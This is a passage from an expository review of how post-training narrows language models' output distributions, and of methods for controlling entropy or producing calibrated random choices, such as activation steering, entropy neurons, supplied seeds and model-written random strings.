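The total variation distance from the uniform distribution is 0.11 for the base model and 0.12 for the base version of Qwen3-8B. The gap between OLMo's logits for 3 and 1 grew from 0.8 nats to about 8.

The same four digits (3, 4, 5 and 7) are the most likely in both versions of OLMo. Together they have 51 percent of the probability in the base model and 98 percent in the reasoning model. If the two rankings were unrelated, the top four would match about once in 210 cases. This suggests that post-training amplified weak preferences the base model already had, although the evidence comes from only one model and one prompt.

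The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the ten digits to sum to one, so the table doesn't show how often the base model would have written something other than a digit. A uniform distribution is also the only target a model can hit by having no strong preference. Gu, De and colleagues conclude only that post-training "may" amplify the failure.

### Scaling the change in the weights

Jang and colleagues prompted the base and tuned models differently, which could account for some of the difference between them. Base models are bad at following bare instructions, so each request to them included three worked examples, while the tuned models received only the request, in chat format.

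To remove it, the researchers gave every model the same prompt, with the three examples, and varied only the weights. They took a base model and its tuned version, which have the same architecture, and subtracted each weight in the base from the corresponding weight in the tuned model. The result, τ, is a list of billions of small changes that together make up the tuning. They then added a fraction α of every change back to the base:

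new weights = base weights + α × τ

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the released tuned model. Values in between give models that nobody trained, on the straight line between those two. Setting α = 1.25 continues along that line, a quarter of its length past the tuned model. For each α, the researchers collected 200 answers per target and computed the probability of the model's most likely answer from its logits.

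| α | OLMo-2, mean TV distance | OLMo-2, top answer | Qwen2.5, mean TV distance | Qwen2.5, top answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.40 | 0.198 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.40 | 0.248 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.43 | 0.291 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.46 | 0.379 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.48 | 0.459 | 0.85 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.55 | 0.519 | 0.95 |

The error rises with α in both models, apart from a negligible dip at the start for OLMo-2. Since the prompt never changes, the weights must be responsible. For Qwen2.5, the step from base to tuned adds 0.26 to the error, compared with 0.34 when the prompts also differed, so the weights account for roughly three quarters of the original gap. (The OLMo-2 tuned model here is the one after supervised fine-tuning only.)

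A model that matched all five targets would give its top answer an average probability of 0.46. The OLMo-2 base model is slightly below this average, and the Qwen2.5 base model is already above it. At α = 1, OLMo-2's average is 0.48, close to the right value, but its error is larger than the base model's. On some targets it concentrates probability that should be spread out, or it gives too much probability to the wrong answers.

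Qwen2.5-Coder is evidence that the effect depends on the kind of extra training rather than the amount. Its developers started from the same Qwen2.5 base and trained it on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions. Its average error was 0.168, slightly below the base's 0.203 and far below the instruction-tuned model's 0.540. The scaling experiment can't isolate which part of instruction tuning is responsible, because τ combines everything that instruction tuning does.

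### Which stage does it

The OLMo-2 developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, and Jang and colleagues measured all of them on the same five targets. The average error rose at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.411 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. It reached 0.442 after the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is right.

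The first two stages added about 0.09 each, and reinforcement learning added only 0.03. But each stage started from the model the previous one produced. A model whose probability is already concentrated has less room to get worse, so the small last increase doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the newer Olmo 3 models through several versions of post-training. They collected 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, such as summarization, mathematics and story writing, and measured how different the responses were in meaning. The "Think" version lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and 4 percent in DPO, then regained 4 percent in reinforcement learning. The "Instruct" version lost 38, 23 and 5 percent at the same stages, so both versions kept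 a little over a third of the base model's diversity.

The training data probably explain much of the difference. Think was trained on 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning began from the narrowed Think checkpoint and recovered a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity. This is consistent with the supervised loss, which moves a model towards the spread of its training examples, whether that spread is wider or narrower than the model's own.

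A third group of models was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and kept 93 percent of its diversity on average. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning is the main cause of the lost diversity. But these models were also much less accurate, solving 50 to 61 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 percent for Think.

Some of the diversity lost in training also consists of wrong answers, so losing it does no harm. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) separates two changes that lower entropy: moving probability from wrong answers to right ones, and narrowing the range of right answers. It defines only the second as collapse. When Karouzos and colleagues kept only correct responses, between 57 and 64 percent of the narrowing remained in mathematics, but less than 10 percent remained on one of the programming tasks. When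 a prompt asks for a 70/30 split between two options, neither option is wrong, so any narrowing is collapse by the definition above.

The Think models reason before they answer, and the reasoning might have caused the narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block so that the models answered directly. Accuracy fell sharply on many tasks, but the diversity of final answers rose slightly on only two tasks and did not rise on the others. The narrowing therefore seems to be in the weights. Their measure compares whole responses, though, and doesn't give the token probabilities at any one position.

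### Why entropy falls during reinforcement learning

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, tracked token entropy while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. For each problem, GRPO sampled eight responses and gave each an advantage A, which was positive if the response scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Average entropy started at about 0.25 nats per token, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero.

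They explain the drop with an approximation for how one update changes the entropy H at one position:

ΔH ≈ −η E[A × (1 − π)² × (ln π + H)]

where π is the probability of the sampled token and η the learning rate. The sign depends on whether ln π is above or below −H. At a position with 0.25 nats of entropy, the dividing line is a probability of 0.78. Rewarding a token above that line lowers the entropy, and rewarding one below it raises the entropy. Penalties have the reverse effect. Xu and colleagues found that the updates that lower entropy outweighed the others throughout early training. When they reweighted the two groups to balance, entropy stayed much more stable and accuracy improved, so the collapse is avoidable even with rewards for single answers.

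The process can reinforce itself, because a more concentrated model samples fewer alternatives for the grader to reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this loop in a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

The approximation treats each logit as a separate adjustable number, but in a real network all contexts share weights, so a reward in one context can change the probabilities in another. Tomihari (2026) analyses this effect in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*. When a response is rewarded, training adjusts the unembedding matrix to raise the logits of the tokens it contains, and this also raises their logits in every other context whose final vector points in a similar direction. Such similarity is common. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model, the average cosine similarity between final vectors from different examples was 0.61, where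 1 means the same direction. Sampled tokens are mostly ones to which the model already gave high probability, so rewarding them tends to concentrate probability further on likely tokens across contexts. This analysis covers only the update to the unembedding matrix, and changes in the earlier layers can work differently.

Tomihari also measured the entropy of the first output token, which depends only on the prompt. It fell with every pass through the training data. This kind of spillover could explain why a model concentrates probability on one answer when asked for a coin flip or a random number, even though its post-training may never have included such requests.

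### Commitment before the first token

Post-training also affects choices that span a whole response, such as its topic. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) ran eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", 50 times each at temperature 1 on an instruction-tuned model and its base model. For all eight prompts, the tuned model's responses covered fewer topics than the base model's, and its most common topic came up more often.

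Researchers argue that the tuned model commits to a topic before it writes anything. The model's repeated use of the same topic doesn't show when it chose that topic, so they forced the response to begin with a few words on a different one, such as "Haggis is". The rest of the tuned model's response had higher token entropy than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. The base model showed the opposite effect.

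A second experiment, on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, showed where some of the topic information is stored. As a network processes text, it stores vectors for each token and uses them to predict later tokens. G. and Lindsey let the model pick a food freely, then replaced the stored vectors for the user's question with those from a question about haggis. When asked whether someone else had written the start of its response, the model now wrongly answered yes. The swap caused this error in all eight topic areas, at least when made at the right moment. The visible text was the same, so the stored vectors for the question must carry information about the intended topic.

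This matters for randomness because the prompt's vectors are the same in every run, so the more completely they determine the topic, the less the sampler can change it.

Entropy varies with context, though. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median token entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text without chat formatting. Those texts differ in many ways, so G. and Lindsey also gave the model identical responses in different formats. Entropy was lower when a response appeared in the assistant's turn, and lower still when the model had written it. The base model showed little of either effect. The tuned model can therefore still produce broad distributions, but training has made them narrow when it writes responses as the assistant, which is how people normally use it.

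### Training a distribution and choosing one

Training can also spread probability out. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained models with the supervised loss given above, setting q to the desired distribution. For random numbers from 1 to 10, q was 0.1 for each number. Training raised the entropy of the models' answers from 1.07–1.88 nats to 2.28–2.30 nats, and the maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30. The researchers trained a number of parameters equal to less than 0.1 percent of the models' total. Untuned models would have needed a temperature above 10 to match that entropy.

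After Zhang and colleagues trained models on five kinds of random choice, such as first names, fruits and dates, every model's entropy also rose on a sixth kind left out of training. *ENVS* reports the same contrast between training methods in computer-using agents. Supervised training on varied examples left entropy above the base model's, while reinforcement learning left it below.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2, an early base model with no post-training, and found that its probabilities were far from uniform when it completed a sentence about a roll of a 20-sided die. All three newer base models missed the five-way targets, so the problem exists before post-training. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, there is good evidence that instruction tuning usually makes the problem worse, and often much worse. Only the developers can run the same test on the largest commercial models, because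 the base versions are not public.

None of these comparisons shows a model choosing its own distribution. They vary the weights and keep the request the same, whereas a test of control keeps the weights the same and varies the request. OLMo's 69 percent on the digit 3 and its base model's flat distribution are therefore not evidence that either model chose how certain to be.

A strong habit doesn't rule out control either. A model could start from a very narrow distribution and still widen it when told to.

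## Raising or lowering uncertainty on instruction

Some models become more or less certain when told to. The main evidence comes from *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* (ICML 2026). The researchers gave a range of open models a choice between two options, neither correct, and told them to make their output as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several models shifted their entropy in the instructed direction, and more explicit prompts worked better.

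A shift of any size in the instructed direction counts as success here, but the change is in the output distribution, which a supervisor reading probabilities would see.

### A choice with no right answer

Using a question with no correct answer removes two complications. First, a model that already puts 99.9 percent on "Paris" as the capital of France has almost no room to become more certain, and it can become less certain only by giving probability to wrong answers, which training has discouraged. If neither option is better, the model can move either way without losing accuracy. Second, a rise in certainty can't come from the model working harder on the question. Giving the model two opposite instructions tests whether the effect reverses with the instruction, which a test of deliberate control needs to show.

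With two options, entropy depends only on the logit gap between them:

| Logit gap (nats) | Split (percent) | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62 / 38 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 73 / 27 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 88 / 12 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 98 / 2 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 99.8 / 0.2 | 0.02 |

Entropy changes slowly with the logit gap when two options are almost equally likely and when one is almost certain. A model told to be as uncertain as possible gets 96 percent of the maximum entropy with a 62/38 split, so it can score well without getting very close to 50/50. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 nats in GPT-4o. If an instruction halved that gap, the entropy would still be only about 0.005 nats. A model that starts with an extreme preference can therefore fail an entropy test even though its logits moved a long way in the right direction. The logit gap is a better measure for such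 models.

Another complication is that rewording a prompt can change a model's output probabilities even when no version of the prompt mentions certainty. Jang and colleagues asked models open-ended survey questions, such as a person's occupation or main news source, 200 times each, using either the same prompt every time or one of ten paraphrases. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, paraphrasing raised the entropy of the pooled answers from 0.73 to 1.91 nats on occupation and from 2.08 to 4.15 nats on policy priorities. Changes to spacing and punctuation had little effect.

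The pooled answers can spread out just because different wordings favour different answers, so this experiment doesn't show that any single distribution became wider. The experiment also shows that rewording a request can change the answers a lot, so a comparison between "be certain" and "be uncertain" should use several wordings of each. The improvement with explicit prompts is some evidence that models follow the instruction, but not decisive evidence, because a more explicit prompt may also contain more words associated with doubt or confidence.

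### From a contrast to a direction

The ICML researchers also looked for the internal cause of the shift by contrasting activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes a text. At each layer, the activations for a token form a vector. In the usual version of the method, researchers run the model on many prompts with one instruction and many with the opposite instruction, average the vectors in each group, and subtract:

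v = mean(h | be uncertain) − mean(h | be certain)

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and position. Subtracting cancels much of what the two groups share, such as the question and the answer format. The result, v, is a direction in activation space along which the two groups differ.

A difference between the groups doesn't show that the direction affects the output. To find out, researchers steer the model: they add a multiple of v to its activations as it runs,

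h′ = h + αv

and let the later layers continue from h′. A positive α should make the model less certain and a negative α more certain. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* reports that steering along such a direction changed entropy even when the prompt contained no instruction about certainty. In such a test the visible text can stay identical, so the added vector must cause the change.

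Rahn et al. (2024) had already used steering to change entropy in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*. They computed a steering vector by combining a model's activations, using weights based on entropy. Adding the vector made an agent's actions more varied, which changes to token sampling alone had not done, and also changed the uncertainty the agent expressed in words. The 2026 result connects steering to instructions because, according to the researchers, models use the steered direction when told to change their uncertainty.

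They take this as a sign that deliberate entropy control has an identifiable internal representation. The direction might instead represent the request, since keeping track of a requested task differs from controlling activations, as a commenter on the forum post *measuring activation control in llms* points out. In that case, steering would act like a hidden instruction to be uncertain, which the later layers carry out. The request would still affect the output probabilities, but the part that adjusts the logits would be somewhere else.

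Steering, in which researchers rather than the model choose α, can show that a direction v is sufficient to change entropy. To test whether the model needs v to follow an instruction about uncertainty, researchers can leave the instruction in the prompt and remove the component of the activations along v. If the instruction then stops working, the model depends on that direction to follow it.

### Less confidence, same ranking

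A model told to be less certain should still give the same answer, so it needs a way to flatten its distribution without changing which token ranks first. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number c preserves the ranking and scales every gap between logits by c. This is equivalent to sampling at temperature 1/c, so values of c below 1 flatten the distribution and values above 1 sharpen it.

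A network can do this with the rescaling step just before the unembedding matrix. In many models this step is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the final vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Leaving out some learned constants, and assuming the mean is already zero,

logits = W x / σ(x)

where x is the final vector, W the unembedding matrix and σ(x) the standard deviation. Now suppose the network adds a vector n that W maps almost to zero. The numerator barely changes, but the standard deviation usually rises:

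logits ≈ W x / σ(x + n)

For example, if x and n have equal length and are at right angles, their sum is √2 times as long as x, so every logit shrinks to 71 percent of its original value. A gap of 3 nats becomes 2.1, and in a two-way choice the leading token's probability falls from 95 to 89 percent, though it remains the most likely token.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models do this. The researchers studied neurons in the last layer, each of which adds its own fixed vector to x, multiplied by how active the neuron is. In GPT-2 Small, they found six neurons with unusually large vectors and almost no direct effect on the logits. This was odd because training penalises large weights, so weights that do nothing should shrink. They call these six neurons entropy neurons, a name from earlier work.

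The unembedding matrix converts the final 768-dimensional vector into logits, but about a dozen directions in that vector's space have almost no effect on any logit. These directions form an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into it.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing a neuron's activation at its average value and measuring the change in the model's prediction loss. They then repeated the measurement while holding the normalisation's divisor constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For the entropy neurons, holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. The entropy neurons therefore work mainly by changing the divisor.

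*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this account on versions of GPT-2 that run without layer normalisation. In the original GPT-2 Medium, disabling the three strongest confidence neurons changed entropy far more than it changed the loss. In the version without normalisation, disabling them had no measurable effect on either.

The network adjusts these neurons according to context. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens so that the model could predict the second copy from the first. Entropy fell sharply in the second copy. When they limited one entropy neuron to its average activation from the first copy, entropy fell by up to another 70 percent, which shows that the neuron had been keeping the model less certain. On ordinary web text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when it was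 confidently wrong. For example, after "Skin Peeling and Mes", the model wrongly gave a high probability to "otherapy".

The signal for this hedging comes from attention heads earlier in the network, components that copy information between tokens. Some of these heads detect repeated text, and when the researchers disabled three of them, the neuron's activation dropped close to its level in the first copy. So earlier layers can detect a context in which confidence should be lower, and the last layer can then lower it. An instruction might act through the same mechanism, but these experiments used ordinary text without instructions about certainty.

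Stolfo and colleagues found a second group, which they call token frequency neurons. These shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, which moves the output toward or away from the token frequencies in the training text. Unlike uniform rescaling, this can change which token ranks first.

All of this work is on older, mostly small models, the largest being LLaMA2 7B. Stolfo and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect to the normalisation in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. They expect that models also regulate confidence in other ways.

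Entropy neurons don't seem to be why post-training makes models so certain. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified the ten strongest candidate entropy neurons in base models and in their post-trained versions. Most were the same neurons, with very similar weights. The paper compared only weights, so those neurons may not be equally active in both versions.

Rescaling alone also cannot explain every shift that an instruction might cause. To shrink a gap of 6.5 nats to 0.5 by rescaling, a network would have to divide all its logits by 13, which would make irrelevant tokens more likely, as a very high temperature does. A model that goes from a strong preference to a nearly even choice must be adjusting the two options' logits relative to each other. The direction in the 2026 paper could therefore work partly or entirely without entropy neurons.

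### What an optimised prompt can reach

Instructions are only one kind of input. In *Distribution Prompting*, Haojin Wang, Zining Zhu and Freda Shi asked a more general question: for a given target distribution over the whole vocabulary, does any prompt make the model produce it? They kept the weights fixed and searched for the prompt that minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target p and the output q:

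KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The researchers searched for two main kinds of prompt, hard and soft. A hard prompt consists of real tokens, which the search replaces one at a time. A soft prompt is a list of vectors fed directly into the network in place of tokens, and these can take any values, including ones that correspond to no text. Most experiments used prompts of five tokens or vectors. For each target, the researchers started the search from several random prompts and kept the best result.

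The researchers built each target by starting from random logits and adjusting them until the distribution had a chosen entropy, from zero up to the maximum for the vocabulary. For GPT-2, Llama3.2-1B, Falcon-7B and Llama3-8B, targets with very low or very high entropy were easiest to match, and those in between were hardest. In Llama3.2-1B, the prompts found for the harder targets produced distributions with more entropy than the targets. Soft prompts generally did better than hard ones.

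Untrained networks with random weights showed the same rise and fall in difficulty, so the pattern can't come only from training, which rewards a model for putting high probability on the single token that came next. Wang and colleagues suspect the architecture or the softmax but leave the cause open. A likely contributor is that the final vector has far fewer numbers than there are logits. A model can match a low-entropy target by raising the logits of a few tokens well above the rest, and a uniform target by making all the logits equal. But a random target with moderate entropy specifies thousands of unrelated probabilities, which a vector of 768 numbers can't set independently.

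The shape of the target distribution also affects how closely models can match it. Moderate-entropy targets were easier to match when one token was much more probable than the others. Distributions produced by language models were easier than random ones with equal entropy, even when they came from a different model or the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the tokens.

"Moderate" entropy here is relative to a maximum of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats, for GPT-2's vocabulary. A 70/30 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.61 nats, near the low end, where soft prompts matched their targets almost perfectly. The difficulty of matching moderate-entropy targets is therefore not a good explanation for why models miss 70/30 when asked for it.

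A small additional test used as targets uniform distributions over 100 tokens of the same part of speech, such as 100 nouns. It covered three pairs of models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and in each pair the instruction-tuned version was harder to push to the target than its base model. This fits other evidence that instruction tuning narrows distributions, though here the narrowing persisted even with a search over prompts.

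These searches show that researchers can steer a model's output, but not that the model can choose it. The search procedure has the target and computes how each change to the prompt would affect the error. The model receives no description of the target, only five vectors that produce the right numbers, and each new target requires a new search. Optimised prompts also move the outputs of the random networks towards a target, although these networks can't understand any request.

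The results are still relevant to control, because a model can't deliberately produce a distribution that no input can elicit. But failing to find an input that elicits a given distribution is weak evidence that none exists, since Wang and colleagues found that the search's outcome could depend heavily on the starting prompt.

### Moving in a direction and stopping at a value

The ability to raise or lower entropy on request is compatible with the failures at exact targets, because exact targets require more precision. A model becomes less certain if it reduces the logit gap between two options by any amount, but to come within five percentage points of a 70/30 split, it needs a gap between 0.62 and 1.10 nats.

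The change needed to hit that range depends on the starting gap. Suppose an instruction always reduces the gap by 1.15 nats. A model that starts at 2 nats ends at 0.85, or about 70/30, while one that starts at 4 nats ends at 2.85, or about 95/5. Both became less certain, as instructed, but only the first reached 70/30, and it did so by luck. The starting gap varies with the question, the wording and the order of the options, so no fixed change will work everywhere.

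A model that answers immediately computes the logits only once, so it can't check the result and correct it. It could estimate the starting gap between the two logits in its earlier layers, work out the difference from the target and apply the right correction, all in the same pass. Or it could ignore its starting preference and set both logits directly from the numbers in the prompt.

The most uncertain distribution over two options is also an exact target, since both options must have a probability of 50 percent. Models can still score well without hitting it, because entropy changes little near 50/50. A 62/38 split has 96 percent of the maximum entropy, even though it misses 50/50 by 12 percentage points.

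The kind of request may matter too. The larger number in a request for 70/30 may bias a model towards one answer, while an instruction to be uncertain favours neither. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o also collapsed on uniform choices.

Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned models that learned to turn a requested number into roughly the right logits in a single forward pass, so none of this makes precise control impossible.

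## Getting random answers through written reasoning and supplied seeds

A model that writes text before it answers can produce answers in a target ratio without precise logits. If the text varies between runs and the answer depends on the part that varies, the answers can split 70/30 across runs even if no single token distribution is 70/30.

Varied reasoning text doesn't by itself make a model's answers random. In Yang and Zhang's coin-flip tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering, but its answers still collapsed toward one side because its conclusion didn't depend on how the reasoning was worded.

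Little randomness is needed. A 70/30 choice has an entropy of 0.61 nats, and a single digit chosen uniformly from 0 to 9 has 2.30 nats. The hard part is making the answer depend on that randomness in the right proportions.

### Several answers in one response

The simplest approach is to ask for several answers in one response, so that the model can see its earlier answers when it writes the later ones. Yang and Zhang asked models for two, three or ten decisions per response, each of which was supposed to be "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise. The first decision still jumped from "0" to "1" at p = 0.5, but the second compensated for it. At p = 0.49 the models wrote "0" and then almost always "1", and just above 0.5 they wrote "1" and then almost always "0".

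The share of "1" answers, averaged over all the decisions in a response, came closer to p when the response contained more decisions. Yang and Zhang measured the gap as four times the area between the observed share and p, over all values of p. A perfect match scores 0, and a share that jumps from 0 to 100 percent at p = 50 percent scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.501 with two decisions, 0.246 with three and 0.138 with ten.

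Most of this improvement requires no randomness. A program that always wrote the same list of D decisions, the one whose share of "1" answers was closest to p, would score 1/D, which is 0.50, 0.33 and 0.10 for lists of two, three and ten decisions. Gemini's score for two decisions is almost the same as this program's. Its score for three is better, which suggests that those lists varied somewhat between runs.

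The number of "1" answers also varied too little between lists. Yang and Zhang collected 1,000 lists of ten decisions, each of which should have been "1" with probability 0.15. With independent flips, about 20 percent of the lists would contain no "1" and 18 percent three or more. Most models wrote exactly one "1" far too often, and Qwen 3 wrote none in about 99 percent of its lists.

Yang and Zhang therefore doubt that picking one answer at random from each list would work. But regular totals do no harm if a program picks only one answer per list, because only the average share of each answer then matters. The program supplies the randomness, so the model only describes the distribution. The remaining error comes from lists whose average share is wrong. For example, if one answer in ten were always "1", the program would pick "1" 10 percent of the time instead of 15.

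Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, compared lists with separate calls on a much larger scale, testing 11 models on 15 distributions. They asked each model either for 1,000 numbers in one response or for one number in each of 1,000 independent calls. A model passed a distribution if a statistical test at the 1 percent level did not reject its numbers. With independent calls, the 11 models together passed only once. With lists, the median model passed one of the 15 distributions and the best passed six.

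The difference is clearest for a 70/30 coin. With independent calls, eight of the 11 models missed the requested share by about 27 percentage points or more. Always giving the likelier outcome would miss by 30. With lists, no model missed by more than 16. Zhao and colleagues attribute the better lists to correction within the response, which separate calls don't allow. But when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 for lists of different lengths, the match with a normal distribution got steadily worse beyond about 1,000 numbers.

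### Earlier answers in view

Gu, De and colleagues requested each answer in a separate call but included earlier answers in the prompt. When the prompt included all the earlier digits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall counts were reasonably close to uniform. When it included only the last digit, the model mostly alternated between low digits (1 and 2) and 7. Qwen3-32B did poorly at producing uniform digits in both conditions, and Gemini did not produce a good normal distribution in either.

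Gemini's counts were good, but it tended to avoid digits it had used recently. In one history that Gu, De and colleagues print, the first ten digits are all different, and so are the next ten. With independent uniform digits, this would happen about once in 7.6 million attempts. Anyone who knew the first nine digits of such a block could predict the tenth with certainty, so this method would be a poor choice against an opponent.

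When asked for a list of 1,024 digits in one response, models often wrote too many or too few, and one list repeated itself every ten digits. Across many runs, the first digits of the lists also didn't match the target distribution, which makes sense because the model has no earlier answers to correct for at that point.

Neither method helps with a single answer to a fresh prompt.

### Supplying a random number

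A supervisor or a program can put a random number in the prompt, so that the model only has to convert it into an answer with ordinary arithmetic. For a 70/30 split, the model could answer A if a uniform random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.7, and B otherwise.

Gu, De and colleagues tested this with several kinds of target. In one example, they included the number 0.6394 in the prompt and asked Qwen3-32B to choose uniformly among seven colours. The model divided the interval from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, one for each colour, and found that the number fell in the fifth, which was purple. For a normal distribution, the model used the inverse of the cumulative distribution function. This function gives the probability of a value at or below x, so its inverse turns a probability back into a value. For example, 0.025 becomes a value 1.96 standard deviations below the mean.

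Only Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more passed the test for uniform digits, and only those with 8 billion or more passed for the normal distribution. The four models that passed the digit test all had a p-value of 0.23, as would happen if they had converted the same supplied numbers without error. Larger models also handled an uneven choice among four directions and a mixture of two normal distributions.

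The researchers then gave the model more of the work. The prompt contained a seed and the code for a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that turns a seed into numbers that look random. The model had to follow the code in its chain of thought without running it. Its answers were correct if they matched what the program would have returned:

| Model | Digits from 0 to 9 (percent correct) | Decimals from 0 to 1 (percent within 0.01) |
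| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 92.3 |

This failed for the normal distribution, where the code generates two uniform numbers and combines them using the Box-Muller transform. By the second number, the generator's internal state had become very large, and the models made mistakes when multiplying it by another large number. A model might therefore fail when it has to generate the number itself, even if it could convert one supplied number into a normal draw.

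Every independent call also needs a new seed. Gu, De and colleagues supplied one by numbering the calls. When they asked the models to generate their own seeds, the same few kept appearing, and the bias returned.

Letting a model run code doesn't guarantee random answers. When Gemini models wrote Python code to pick a digit, the answers barely varied. The models usually left out the seed, and the program that ran the code appeared to start each call from the same state. Telling the models to seed the random number generator with the current time made them more reliable, though Gemini 2.5 did not always do so.

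When the prompt contains the seed, the mix of answers appears only across different prompts. Repeated runs of any one prompt should almost all give the same answer, because the seed and the rule determine it. Whoever supplied the seed can work out the correct answer in advance.

### A seed the model writes itself

When the model writes its own seed, the prompt can stay the same in every run. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) instructs the model to write a random string and then manipulate it to choose an answer with the requested probabilities. The randomness comes from the sampler as the model writes the string, and the model then calculates its answer from that string.

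Suppose the target is 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and the model writes "k7Rq2m". Computers store characters as numbers, and the standard codes for these six are 107, 55, 82, 113, 50 and 109. They add up to 516, which ends in 6. If last digits from 0 to 6 mean A and those from 7 to 9 mean B, the answer is A. If the string had ended in "n" instead of "m", the sum would have been 517 and the answer would have been B.

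The characters don't have to be uniform for this to work. Suppose each character has an odd code with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The sum of two codes is then odd 42 percent of the time, and the sum of five is odd 50.5 percent of the time. Adding more characters brings the split closer to 50/50, because each one can change whether the sum is odd or even.

Misaki and Akiba prove a general version. Let M be the number of possible remainders after dividing the sum by M, and let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the remainders of the i-th character's code and a uniform distribution. If the characters are independent and M is a prime number no larger than the alphabet, the distance between the sum's remainders and uniform is at most

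(√(M − 1) / 2) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ)

for a string of n characters. Every character with dᵢ below 0.5 shrinks the bound. With remainders from 0 to 9, M isn't prime and some extra care is necessary. If all the codes happened to be even, for instance, the sum could never be odd.

Each character a language model writes depends on the ones before it. A second theorem covers this case, as long as no next character is ever too predictable. It replaces the sum with a randomly chosen hash function, which scrambles a string into a number. The error again shrinks as the string gets longer.

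Misaki and Akiba tested the prompt on five models, collecting 100 independent answers per target and repeating this ten times. They measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and is zero when the two match. The next table shows this error in thousandths for a 30/70 coin and for a choice among nine options, one with probability 0.36 and the others with 0.08 each.

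| Model | 30/70 coin, plain prompt | 30/70 coin, with string | Nine options, plain prompt | Nine options, with string |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| Conventional random number generator | 1.9 | 1.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

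With the plain prompt, GPT-4o always answered with the likelier side of the coin in all ten repetitions, which scores 117.3. With the string, its typical error fell to about 13 percentage points, still well above what chance alone would produce. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write long chains of thought, did about as well as the random number generator on the coin.

DeepSeek-R1 also did well with 2 to 64 options. Having the model write a random string worked better than raising the temperature, putting example answers in the prompt, or using 50 paraphrases of the prompt with the options in random order. The paraphrases helped when the options were meant to be equally likely but much less when they weren't, probably because shuffling the options spreads the answers out without moving them towards any particular proportions. Supplying a different random string in the prompt for each call also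 helped, but less than a model-written string when the target probabilities were unequal. Misaki and Akiba suspect that models write strings that are easier for them to calculate with.

The prompt doesn't prescribe a calculation, so the model has to choose one. When the options were meant to be equally likely, DeepSeek-R1 mostly added up the character codes. For unequal probabilities, it often used a rolling hash, which multiplies each code by a power of a fixed number before adding, so the order of the characters also affects the result.

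The method also worked in competition. The model played 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns in an opponent's moves. Only the programs could see the history of the match. The model's average score was close to zero when it used a string, but it lost when the prompt told it to choose randomly without one.

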